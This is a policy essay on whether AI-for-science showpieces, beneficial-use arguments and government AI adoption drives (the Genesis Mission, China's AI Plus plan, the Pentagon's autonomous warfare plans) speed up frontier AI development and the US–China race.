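Their first objection is that the AI race has no finish line like the Moon landing, so a country that leads has to keep leading. They think it could win for good only by conquering its rival or permanently disabling it, which few people mean by winning.

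The other objection is that a leader who speeds up often speeds up its competitors too, because they learn from its work. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of its models to work through problems at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model. Competitors can also learn from a model's answers. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

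Arbel and Tokson accept that some leads last. A few countries have led in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines for decades, because these depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down. They also accept that an American lead in AI is worth something. But they object that talk of a race makes people treat this modest advantage as a reason to skip the cost-benefit analysis that other technologies get.

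The critique is weakest if AI becomes good at improving itself, because a lead of a few months might then grow instead of shrinking. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent this, but nobody can be sure. If they are wrong, the case for speed would grow stronger, but so would the case for restraint, because the race would be far more dangerous.

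### Whether the argument persuades people

The PAC Leading the Future thinks that wider adoption of AI, from daily use to app downloads, helps to counter "AI-doomer" sentiment, according to Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* (2026). If so, a hospital that adopts a useful AI tool slightly weakens support for restraint, even if it pays nothing to a frontier developer.

The group's own May 2026 poll doesn't test this. Of 1,000 registered voters, 52% expected AI to have a positive effect and 36% a negative one. But someone can expect AI to do good and still want strict rules for it, as most people do with medicines. Even if frequent users were more optimistic, the optimism might have come first and led them to use AI.

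Other polls are less encouraging for the industry. Gallup found that only 18% of Americans aged 14 to 29 feel hopeful about AI, although young people generally use chatbots more than older people do. In a poll that Transformer cited in 2024, both Republican and Democratic voters thought a careful, controlled approach mattered more than being the first country to get extremely powerful AI.

An experiment could separate the effect of the message from the opinions people already hold. Researchers would randomly assign people to read about cancer screening, competition with China or something unrelated. They would then ask separately whether AI companies should build stronger models faster and whether the government should require safety tests. With 1,000 people in each group, a difference of more than about four percentage points would be unlikely to arise by chance. To test whether using AI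 changes opinions, they could give some people a helpful AI tool for a few months and compare their answers with those of people on a waiting list for it.

The 2026 elections are a rougher test. Leading the Future and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Cryptocurrency and AI super PACs spent a total of $250 million, and in competitive races most of the money backed losing candidates, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported lost.

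These defeats are weak evidence about whether voters believe in AI's benefits, because it was a good year for Democrats and many of the advertisements didn't discuss AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) found AI super PACs running advertisements that never mentioned the technology. These groups could afford to find out what persuades voters, and they would probably have praised AI more if that had worked well. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reported that the groups were changing tactics because of a backlash in both parties.

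### Cover or sincere justification

Some critics say that developers cite beneficial uses as cover, meaning that the developers would want faster development anyway and mention the benefits because those sound better than profit or power. An advocate is sincere if they want speed for the sake of the benefit and would change their mind on learning that the benefit was small or that slower development could deliver it too. Both sincere and insincere advocates can defeat a law that would slow development.

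Whether advocates of faster cures are sincere matters to anyone trying to reach a compromise. Lawmakers could offer to exempt medical AI from a rule and speed up drug trials in return for slower training of frontier models. A sincere advocate should at least be interested, while someone using cures as a pretext for faster AI development would find another objection.

New York's RAISE Act, which requires safety protocols from the largest AI companies, provided something close to this test. Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded legislators to weaken its reporting requirements and reduce its penalties. According to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Leading the Future then supported the final law, though it spent about $8 million opposing Alex Bores, a sponsor who had wanted a stricter version. Neither the weaker reporting requirements nor the lower penalties made it easier to develop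 a drug or screen for cancer. The group's main concern therefore seems to have been the burden on companies, although its members may sincerely believe that such burdens slow useful work.

Changing the argument to suit the audience is weaker evidence of pretext, since sincere people also choose the message most likely to persuade. Hidden payments also reveal little about the sponsor's motives, but they mean that an influencer's apparent conviction should be given no weight. Internal documents would be better evidence. If a company's directors discussed medical benefits only when preparing for congressional hearings, and never when deciding whether to train the next model, the benefits were probably a pretext. Choices that slow a company down are also useful evidence. Amodei has praised AI's medical promise as warmly as anyone, yet Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks, which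 would be odd for a company that used that promise only to excuse speed.

For someone funding a hospital tool, the advocates' motives matter less than whether the tool changes a political outcome. Suppose a law would delay frontier development by six months, and the tool's success lowers the law's chance of passing by 0.1 percentage points. The expected effect is to bring frontier development forward by about four hours, somewhat less than the seven hours from a programme that pays developers $100 million a year. If the chance falls by one percentage point, the expected effect is nearly two days.

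The lower figure is more plausible for most tools, because lobbyists already have plenty of medical success stories and rely mostly on other arguments. A famous success could matter more, especially if its makers testify against a law. A funder can reduce that risk by barring the developer from using the project in lobbying and by asking the hospitals to explain publicly which rules would have delayed their tool.

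## AI-for-science projects and competition between developers

Investors, competing developers and foreign governments also pay attention to AI's scientific successes. Some of these successes are showpieces, which a developer or government publicises to show what its AI can do, such as beating a champion at a board game or proving a famous theorem.

A high-profile AI-for-science project can increase competition by attracting investment and researchers to its developer. It can also prompt a rival to speed up, or help officials obtain public money for compute.

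But AI-for-science projects might reduce competition instead. A system built for one scientific problem may need only a tiny fraction of the chips that a frontier model needs, and the engineers building it aren't building the next frontier model. If developers could win enough prestige this way, they would have less reason to seek it by building more capable general models. This seemed possible for a while, but by late 2026 general models were producing the most celebrated results, so a developer that wanted scientific prestige had a reason to work at the frontier.

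### AlphaGo and AlphaFold

AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017. It could only play Go, but governments took it as a sign of what AI would soon do in other fields. Two days after the first match, South Korea announced plans to invest $863 million in AI. CSET's *Assessing South Korea's AI Ecosystem* reports that the country's president credited the "AlphaGo shock" with persuading people that AI mattered. Two professors who advised the Chinese government told The New York Times that the matches had spurred politicians to invest, according to the think tank CNAS (2017).

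Less than two months after Ke Jie's defeat, the Chinese government published a plan to make the country the world's centre of AI innovation by 2030. The investor Kai-Fu Lee says Chinese venture capitalists responded to that plan. In 2017 they supplied 48% of the world's venture funding for AI, more than American investors for the first time.

AlphaGo was probably less influential than this sequence suggests. Officials could hardly have assembled $863 million in two days, or written a national plan with targets through 2030 in two months, so they had probably begun earlier. The match against Lee Sedol might still have prompted the Chinese plan, since it took place 16 months before the plan was published. But the 48% figure includes more than half a year of investment made before the plan appeared on 20 July. Chinese technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set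 targets, according to New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018). DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017), published 12 days after the plan, describes a boom already under way, with investors' schedules full of meetings with chatbot start-ups.

Commercial competition in the United States also began without AlphaGo's victories. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and OpenAI's founders announced their company in December 2015, three months before AlphaGo's match in Seoul. AlphaGo may still have brought forward political attention and some state funding.

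AlphaFold is the best example of a prestigious project that might have directed competition between developers toward something harmless. It predicts a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks, which biologists had tried to do for decades. DeepMind trained the 2020 version in a few weeks on hardware it compared to 100 to 200 graphics processors. Colossus 1, the data centre that Anthropic rents, holds the equivalent of about 300,000 much newer ones. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, so the company gained scientific prestige with very little compute.

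AlphaFold prompted rivals to do more protein research. A university laboratory in Seattle built a similar system called RoseTTAFold, and Meta built one called ESMFold. Biologists gained more tools, but none of these systems could do broader tasks such as writing code or running a company.

DeepMind's AlphaFold gave Google scientific prestige, but not a chatbot that could compete with ChatGPT. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, and the combined group went on to build the Gemini frontier models.

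### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, led by the Department of Energy, is the US government's programme for using AI in science. It aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. Researchers are to use government supercomputers and datasets to train scientific models and build AI agents that plan and run experiments.

President Trump created the Genesis Mission in November 2025 through the White House's *Executive Order 14363—Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). In the order, he placed the mission within a "race for global technology dominance", compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and promised "dramatic acceleration in AI development and utilization". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) lists winning the AI race among the mission's aims. The mission is therefore only partly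 selective acceleration, because its founders wanted faster AI development as well as faster science.

The Genesis Mission's projects are just as mixed. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists early detection of biological threats and research on childhood cancer, but also faster design of nuclear weapon components. Another project is meant to produce more efficient chips for AI computing. If it succeeded, every frontier developer could train larger models for the same money, which might speed up frontier development far more than the fees a cancer programme pays to developers.

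More than 15 federal agencies had committed over $5 billion to the Genesis Mission by July 2026. That month, the Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million in support from outside partners, including compute, access to AI models and direct funding. By November, industry had committed $2.5 billion, and the number of participating organisations had grown from about 40 to about 70 (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*).

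For now, companies are giving more to the mission than one would expect if it were mainly a subsidy for them. The $2.5 billion equals about three weeks of Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter of 2026. The real cost to the companies may be lower if they count free use of their models at full price.

Even if the government spent the whole $5 billion on frontier developers' services, the effect would be modest. If it did so within one year, and nobody else would have supplied the money, the spending would add about 4.8% to the $105 billion run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic. The earlier formula gives a speed-up of about two weeks. If a tenth of the money reached the developers, the speed-up would be about a day and a half. Even a tenth may be too high, because the commitments also cover datasets, research facilities and grants to scientists.

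Describing the Genesis Mission as a race has so far done little to persuade Congress to fund it. Republicans had repeatedly presented the mission as essential to staying ahead of China, according to ChinaTechNews' *US pushes AI science race against China* (2026), and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had called it "the crown jewel of American AI for science". But both chambers rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the Department of Energy's AI and quantum office in 2027, and a Senate draft provided at most $467.8 million for Genesis work across three offices.

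Some of the money may replace other research funding. Kratsios acknowledged that overall federal research funding was set to fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Darío Gil, who runs the mission, rejects reports that his office is diverting research funds to it (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). If the reports are right, B is only what the AI projects achieve minus what the displaced research would have achieved.

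The Department of Energy had chosen 278 Genesis Mission projects by July and 297 by October, when it announced $159 million for projects entering their second phase, according to Graham (2026), *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*. It is too early to expect many treatments or new materials from this work. Meanwhile, the ambition has grown, and the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes the goal as "Super Intelligence (SI) for science".

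The effect on frontier developers will depend partly on whose computers and models the scientists use. Gil has been particularly vocal about the government's shortage of AI supercomputers, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*. The Department of Energy (2026) plans to build one new machine with the chip company AMD and two with Oracle and Nvidia. In August it announced a plan to develop open-weight models for science with companies, laboratories and universities, according to DeepTech's *美国AI4S战略进入实施阶段，能源部牵头打造“创世纪”开放科学大模型* (2026). Scientists who ran these models on public machines would pay frontier developers nothing. If they relied on donated access to commercial models instead, their laboratories would probably start paying for it once the donations ended.

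China also has a programme for AI in science, and officials in each country can point to the other's. The Star's *China launches super-powered AI science system* (2026) describes the Genesis Mission as "Washington's answer" to an initiative that Beijing launched in August 2025, and reports on a new Chinese system for connecting scientific data and computing power. But China had launched an earlier programme in March 2023, according to IGCC's *Inside China’s AI for Science Strategy*. The new Chinese system appeared within six weeks of Trump's order, which is hardly enough time to build it, so engineers must have started before they knew of the order.

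### The mathematics results of 2026

djbinder (2026) recalls in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that in mid-2025 the most impressive AI result in mathematics was OpenAI and Google DeepMind reaching gold-medal standard in a contest for high-school students. A little over a year later, the same companies and Anthropic were solving problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve for generations.

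| Date in 2026 | Developer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| September | OpenAI | A solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow |
| 6 October | OpenAI | 372 results on open problems across mathematics |
| 20 November | Anthropic | A stronger Navier–Stokes result and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers |
| 24 November | OpenAI | The exact exponent for multiplying large matrices, and solutions to two famous problems in optimisation |
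| 2 December | Google DeepMind | Two papers in number theory, one proving a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture |

The two Navier–Stokes results are the best evidence that the companies were responding to each other. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution about two months after OpenAI's (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). On the same day, Alpöge announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of computer code, which independent mathematicians checked with several programs.

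OpenAI's next release came four days later. Anthropic's announcement may have influenced the date of this November release, but it can't have started all the work behind it. OpenAI had already published its faster method for multiplying matrices in October, according to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4* (Maier, 2026). DeepMind's number theory work came from a team of AI agents guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026). That work probably also took longer than the gap between announcements.

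Mathematics might seem an ideal area for AI companies to compete in. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he expected some of the ideas to become useful once people understand them. If companies used their best chips to work on theorems, they would have fewer for developing stronger models.

Proving the theorems took very few chips. The average October result used about as much compute as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly estimate that this compute cost $100 to $1,000. OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems. If the failures cost as much as the successes, the total was between $400,000 and $4 million, which is less than OpenAI takes in per hour.

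Almost all the math results OpenAI released came from one AI agent responding to one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). The expensive part was building the model, which OpenAI did mostly for other reasons, including commercial ones. The theorems were therefore very cheap advertising for the model. Producing them didn't use up compute that might have gone to the next model or create much need for more compute.

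AI-for-science projects may have their greater influence by showing what AI can do, which can strengthen both the race to build more capable AI and the opposition to it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky's observation that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected one in 2035. Yudkowsky argues that the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can reliably test, including "make AI better at making AI". That belief gives investors a reason to put in more money and lawmakers a reason to restrain development. Aaronson wants mathematicians and computer scientists to press companies to pace AI progress.

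AI-for-science projects could also help developers recruit. OpenAI and Anthropic obtained their best results with unreleased models, which gives mathematicians who want the strongest tools a reason to work at a developer. Alpöge had access to such a model as an Anthropic employee. One example doesn't show how many others will follow, and a mathematician working on number theory may contribute little to the next model.

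### From specialised systems to general models

Developers used to treat science as "a mere pit stop" on the way to artificial general intelligence, according to Republic of Science's *AI for Science*, but by late 2025 they had made it a goal in its own right. The systems they use have also changed. DeepMind built AlphaFold only for proteins, whereas the mathematics results of 2026 came from general models.

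Protein research is now moving in the same direction. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that its general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Specialised models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. The designs were meant to bind to five targets, as a drug might bind to a molecule involved in a disease. About 11% did, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026).

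A success rate of 11% is more useful than it sounds, because a laboratory can test many designs. If each design independently has an 11% chance of binding, the chance that at least one of 20 binds is

1 − 0.89^20

or about 90%. The true chance would be lower for a difficult target. Binding is also only the first step towards a medicine, which must be safe and work in patients.

This change ties scientific benefits more closely to frontier development. OpenAI says it is working to release the model that produced its October theorems, and customers impressed by the mathematics could pay to use the same model to write software. DeepMind couldn't have sold AlphaGo or AlphaFold for that purpose.

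Halting the training of larger general models would hold back science more now than it would have in 2020. DeepMind could still have built AlphaFold if governments had imposed a halt that year, but a halt today would delay any discovery that needs a stronger general model. This supports Matthew Barnett's view that people can't get most of AI's medical benefits without general agents.

The protein results don't prove him right, because specialised models did part of the work. An experiment could measure how much the general model added. Researchers would design proteins for the same targets with specialised tools alone, with an older open-weight model directing those tools, and with the newest frontier model directing them. They would then test equal numbers of designs from each method in the lab, without knowing which method produced which design. If the older model did nearly as well as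 the newest one, funders could support protein design without paying for frontier models. If only the newest model did well, the benefit would depend on frontier development, and a funder would have to weigh that benefit against the lost time.

### How much competition would have happened anyway

Most of the competition between developers would probably have happened without the showpiece science projects. OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue had already surged by August, before the mathematics results in the table, mostly because programmers and businesses were paying for other abilities. The prestige of those results may still help attract more customers.

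AlphaGo could have had a larger effect, because governments gave AI much less attention in 2016. It could plausibly have brought some state programmes forward by months or even a year or two. This would have brought frontier AI forward by much less, because companies were already funding most frontier research and some of the state money went to other work.

The recent mathematical results have probably sped up AI development by less than the one to four weeks that Christiano estimated for ChatGPT, because they haven't created a mass market as ChatGPT did.

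The effect could be larger if a showpiece makes executives willing to take more risks. A company that fears losing its lead may shorten safety tests or release a model early, and neither decision would appear in its spending on compute. Because the Riemann proof surprised forecasters, researchers could look for such effects by comparing the plans that OpenAI and Google had made by 19 November with what the companies did over the following months. Signs of an effect would include larger chip orders, earlier releases and staff moved from safety to capability research. Researchers would also have to allow for other reasons to change plans, such as changes in customers or prices. If the plans stayed much the same, even a result this famous would have had little effect on the race.

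## Government adoption drives and international rivalry

When a government orders every ministry, school and army unit it runs to use AI, rival governments notice. Such an order can spread AI much more widely than a charity can by bringing a tool to a few hundred hospitals.

Governments promote AI partly to improve public services. In *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), calls for health assistants that everyone can use and for AI that helps doctors with diagnosis. It also expects AI to become a major source of economic growth by 2030. Armed forces want AI because they expect it to win battles. Governments may also need AI to oversee AI, since inspectors working by hand could hardly keep up with companies that automate most of their work.

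Some of these motives create more rivalry than others. A good diagnostic tool helps patients whatever other countries' hospitals use, but the value of a drone force depends on its advantage over the enemy's.

### Targets and results

In July 2025, the White House published its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race". The plan has few numerical targets, but it told federal agencies to give frontier language models to all employees whose work could benefit from them. It also described slow adoption by large organisations as a bigger obstacle than any shortage of models. That same month, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to supply federal agencies with their chatbots for a year at a nominal price of $1.

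Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that AI adoption by US agencies had sped up in recent years and that a handful of large agencies accounted for most of it. The armed forces are furthest ahead. Every regional command uses Maven, Palantir's digital map and mission-control system, and in March 2026 the Pentagon decided to give it stable long-term funding, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

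China's AI Plus plan, which dates from August 2025, has firmer targets. The State Council wants new smart devices and AI agents to reach a "penetration rate" of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. It also wants China to have fully become a "smart society" by 2035. In December 2026, officials said AI had reached more than 80% penetration in key industries and that the country had set up more than 30 national pilot bases, where companies test AI before wider use (Xinhua, *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application*, 2026).

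China may not have met its 2027 target early, because the target covers devices and agents, while the 80% figure covers industries. Xinhua also doesn't explain how officials counted, so a mine with a single AI camera might count as much as one run entirely by AI. A Chinese economist quoted by Xinhua expects mining, energy, manufacturing and logistics to adopt AI first, and advises schools and hospitals not to rush.

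The European Union has a looser target, for 75% of companies to use AI, cloud computing or large-scale data analysis by 2030, so a company could count towards it without using any AI. In *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, an overview of AI competition, the Chinese commentator Zhou (2026) writes that only 13% of EU companies use AI, though that figure appears to date from 2024. In October 2025 the European Commission announced about €1 billion for its Apply AI strategy, which includes a network of centres for AI-assisted medical screening.

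### Governments as customers and dependants

Government contracts have so far added little to developers' income. If OpenAI and Anthropic had each received their full $200 million from the Pentagon in one year, the payments would have added about 0.4% to their combined run rate of $105 billion. By the formula used earlier for a programme's fees, that would bring frontier development forward by about 27 hours. The $1 deals brought in almost nothing, although agencies that have come to rely on a chatbot may pay full price later.

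The terms of a contract can matter more than its value. A strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued in January 2026 requires that the armed forces receive the latest frontier models within 30 days of public release, according to GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. A buyer that insists on the newest model rewards the developer that released it.

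Dependence could also make a government reluctant to restrain its suppliers. Zhou writes that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has been discussing with leading AI companies whether to place about 5% of their shares in a vehicle that the government would choose. A 5% stake in Anthropic would be worth $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation of its November share sale. A safety rule that cut the company's value by a fifth would then cost the public $15 billion on paper, and officials would have to defend that loss.

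But the Pentagon has acted like a customer that can switch suppliers. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recounts that in February 2026 it fell out with Anthropic over several matters, including whether it could use Claude in fully autonomous weapons. Zhou adds that the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk". It had contracts with four developers, so it could risk a dispute with one. The dispute also shows that a government may want its supplier to set fewer limits on use, and a developer that refuses can lose the business to a less careful competitor.

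### Telling civilian from military AI

A foreign government usually can't tell what another country's AI is for. China's State Council included farm drones, elderly care and disaster relief in its plan, but it also asked officials to get better at using AI for "maintaining and shaping national security". A drone that sprays fields could also carry a camera over a border. Chinese analysts have the same problem with the United States. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025), written for Forethought, reports that the Defense Department accounted for 70 to 90% of federal AI contracts, so anyone who judged American adoption by those contracts would conclude that it was mostly military.

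Arbel and Tokson describe the result as a security dilemma, in which one state takes defensive measures, another sees them as a threat and responds, and both end up less secure. Each round of spending then looks like further evidence of a race.

States can fall into this trap without being paranoid. Suppose a country's analysts see a rival putting AI into ports, farms and hospitals. To use invented numbers, they think there is an 80% chance that the programme is harmless and a 20% chance that it will give the rival a serious military advantage. Their country loses 10 points if it does nothing and the threat is real, and one point if it speeds up its own programme and the threat isn't real. The expected loss is 2 points (0.2 × 10) from doing nothing and 0.8 points (0.8 × 1) from speeding up, so the country should speed up even though its analysts think the rival's programme is probably harmless.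 It should hold back only if they put the chance of a real threat below one in 11.

That calculation leaves out how the rival will react. If a needless speed-up alarms the rival and leads to a loss of five points instead of one, the expected loss rises to four points, and doing nothing becomes the better choice. Officials who think of AI as a race are likely to leave out this loss, because they assume the rival is already going as fast as it can.

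The Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command is an example of adoption that a rival can hardly ignore. Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It is meant to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star commander and get drones and robots into use quickly. Hegseth said the war in Ukraine had shown the need for a system that can adapt rapidly, more than for any particular drone.

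A memo of 30 November set the timetable for the Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The Pentagon is to discuss the command's legal powers with Congress by the end of December and send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. The command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. It needs legislation, but according to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

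The Pentagon also requested $54.6 billion in 2027 funding for the group it intends to turn into the command. That is about 240 times the group's first budget of $225 million and more than the Pentagon requested for the whole Marine Corps (The Cipher Brief's *Pentagon's Bet on Autonomous Warfare*).

Very little of the $54.6 billion needs to reach frontier developers, because cheap drones run small models on their own chips, and factories, motors and explosives would take most of the budget. If 1% of the money went to OpenAI and Anthropic in one year, it would bring frontier development forward by about a day and a half. If a rival responded by building more drones, war would become more dangerous, but language models would not become more capable.

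But a rival may not draw that distinction. In the same speech, Hegseth launched a project on the future of warfare and named Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI is a frontier developer, as one of its directors. He had already written that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", in a passage that Arbel and Tokson quote. Zhou concludes that the United States treats AI as an important national security tool, and mentions foreign press reports that US forces used generative AI to choose targets in operations against Iran.

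The effect on the frontier also depends on which government is alarmed. China is still months behind the United States, so if American adoption led China to narrow the gap by a month, the world's most capable model would be no better than before. The frontier would advance only if American developers then sped up to restore their lead. Chinese adoption that alarms the US government can advance the frontier sooner, because it puts pressure directly on the country where the leading developers work.

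### When falling behind becomes a statistic

Governments have also begun to compare their AI progress with that of other countries. The AI Action Plan told the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to regularly compare AI adoption by American security services with adoption by those of competitors and adversaries, and to adjust their own programmes accordingly. People's Daily Online's *中国、AIの発展速度と応用規模で世界をリード* (2026) reports that China's planning agency announced in November 2026 that the country led the world in the speed of AI development and the scale of AI use.

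A country can reach a target of 90% adoption and stop, whatever other countries do, but only one country can be first. If the United States and China each raised their use of AI by ten points, both populations might benefit, yet neither government would have gained on the other, and both would have a reason to go faster.

Official measures also count use, which is easier to count than benefit. Hospitals that installed Epic's sepsis tool would have raised any adoption figure, even though the tool missed two thirds of cases. An official whose promotion depends on the figure has little reason to remove such a tool. A drive measured by use can therefore increase t in the comparison B − vt without increasing B.

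### Why a government that can't use AI can't govern it

Vaintrob makes the best-developed case for government adoption. She thinks the American government is falling behind the private sector in using AI and that this could leave it unable to cope with the dangers AI creates. Private job advertisements were four times as likely as public ones to involve AI. The government has old computer systems, slow purchasing rules and too few technical staff, and its employees risk blame for trying something new but gain little if it works.

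She gives three reasons for hurrying.

- Regulators need AI to follow what AI companies are doing. The government's standards institute, for instance, could use it to test new models quickly, and officials could automatically monitor whether exporters obey controls on AI chips.
- Companies and officials who use AI well could gain power at the expense of institutions that don't. A government without its own experts would also depend on what its suppliers told it.
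- A government that moves slowly now may have to move recklessly later. After a crisis, agencies might install AI everywhere with little testing, just when the systems have become more powerful and fewer companies sell them.

The last reason is that starting early may prevent rushed adoption later. An agency that started with one low-risk task in 2025 would have several years' experience of what goes wrong by the time an emergency came.

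Vaintrob also argues that a fixed delay becomes more serious as AI progress speeds up. Suppose AI doubles in capability every year and the government is always two years behind. When companies have AI at level 4, the government has level 1, a gap of 3. Two years later the levels are 16 and 4, a gap of 12, but the companies' AI is still four times as capable. Whether the government's position has worsened depends on the task. An inspector who uses AI to check a company's accounts may need only a fixed fraction of the company's ability, while a defender against cyberattacks may fail completely once the attackers' tools pass a certain level.

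Unlike many supporters of adoption, Vaintrob warns that other countries may see American adoption as a threat and speed up their own, leading to a reckless "automation race". She also expects government purchases to increase investment in AI and perhaps leave society less time to prepare. A commenter on *The AI Adoption Gap* wanted a more thorough account of the downsides, starting with the government's growing dependence on AI systems.

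Most of her recommendations are very unlikely to alarm a rival country. She calls for higher pay for technical staff, better-organised data and a larger budget for the standards institute, and these would bring frontier developers almost no revenue. She also wants different officials to handle buying AI and regulating it, so that a supplier can't use its contracts to influence the rules. She advises governments to avoid concentrating on military AI and to look for uses that benefit other countries too.

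Her argument therefore supports a narrower kind of adoption than most national plans include. A regulator that can test frontier models makes restraint easier to enforce, which would lower t. Using a chatbot to write a tax office's letters may be useful, but it doesn't help enforce restraint.

### Whether spreading AI could replace the race to build it

If national power came mainly from using AI widely, governments could compete by putting it into clinics and factories without racing to build more capable systems. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding offers a theory to support that premise in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which eventually change almost every industry. Ding argues that the country that gains most power is the one that spreads such a technology most widely through its economy, whereas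 many accounts credit the country that made the breakthroughs.

In the late 19th century, for example, Germany led in important parts of the chemical industry, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts across American manufacturing, which depended on training large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers. A century later, Japan excelled in semiconductors and consumer electronics, but the United States used computers in more of its economy. On this view, a government that wants to be powerful in 2050 should worry less about owning the best model than about whether an average hospital has someone who can run a good one.

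Ding's theory rests on a few industrial revolutions, each of which took decades. The theory would be a poor guide if AI came to do most AI research, because the leading country might then gain an overwhelming advantage before its rivals finished training their engineers. The theory also concerns economic power, and a military breakthrough could matter before it spread through any economy.

Even if Ding is right, adoption slows the race only if governments follow his advice and spend less on frontier AI. Their plans suggest that they want both wider adoption and more capable frontier AI.

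| Government | Goal for adoption | Support for the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Frontier models for all federal staff who could benefit, and for the armed forces within 30 days of release | Fewer rules for developers, and political backing for Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project |
| China | More than 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030 | AI chips, very large computing clusters and research on new model designs |
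| European Union | 75% of companies using AI, cloud computing or data analysis by 2030 | €20 billion for "gigafactories", data centres large enough to train frontier models |

The EU's figures are the easiest to compare. Zhou's figure for the gigafactories is about 20 times the budget of Apply AI. Yet no government had more reason to choose adoption over the frontier, since few European companies use AI and no European developer leads the field. The AI Plus plan emphasizes adoption the most, but the State Council also included chips, clusters and model research in it, alongside health assistants and farm machinery.

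This test is crude because adoption plans might still have kept frontier spending lower than it would otherwise have been. Much of the money is also private, including most of Stargate's. Tracking budgets over several years would give better evidence, by showing whether governments that spend more on hospital AI and training then spend less on large clusters than similar governments do.

Chips that serve factories and clinics can't be used for research at the same time, so a shortage may force China to choose between adopting AI widely and developing more capable models, a choice its policy has avoided. American officials who see AI Plus as a threat should consider that meeting its targets may slow China's frontier developers while chips stay scarce. The effect would be smaller if clinics and factories ran small, efficient models, and it would end once China could make enough chips.

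### What Washington and Beijing said in November 2026

In late September, just after a summit with Chinese President Xi Jinping, President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He called fears about AI a hoax and rejected cooperation because "we're leading by a lot", according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026).

By early November Trump had softened his position. "I don't mind guardrails," he told CBS, as long as they didn't put the country in "a deep second position" behind China, which he said had no such restrictions (Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026)). China does have restrictions. In its 2025 plan, the State Council asks officials to improve the existing system under which AI services undergo security assessments and register with the authorities.

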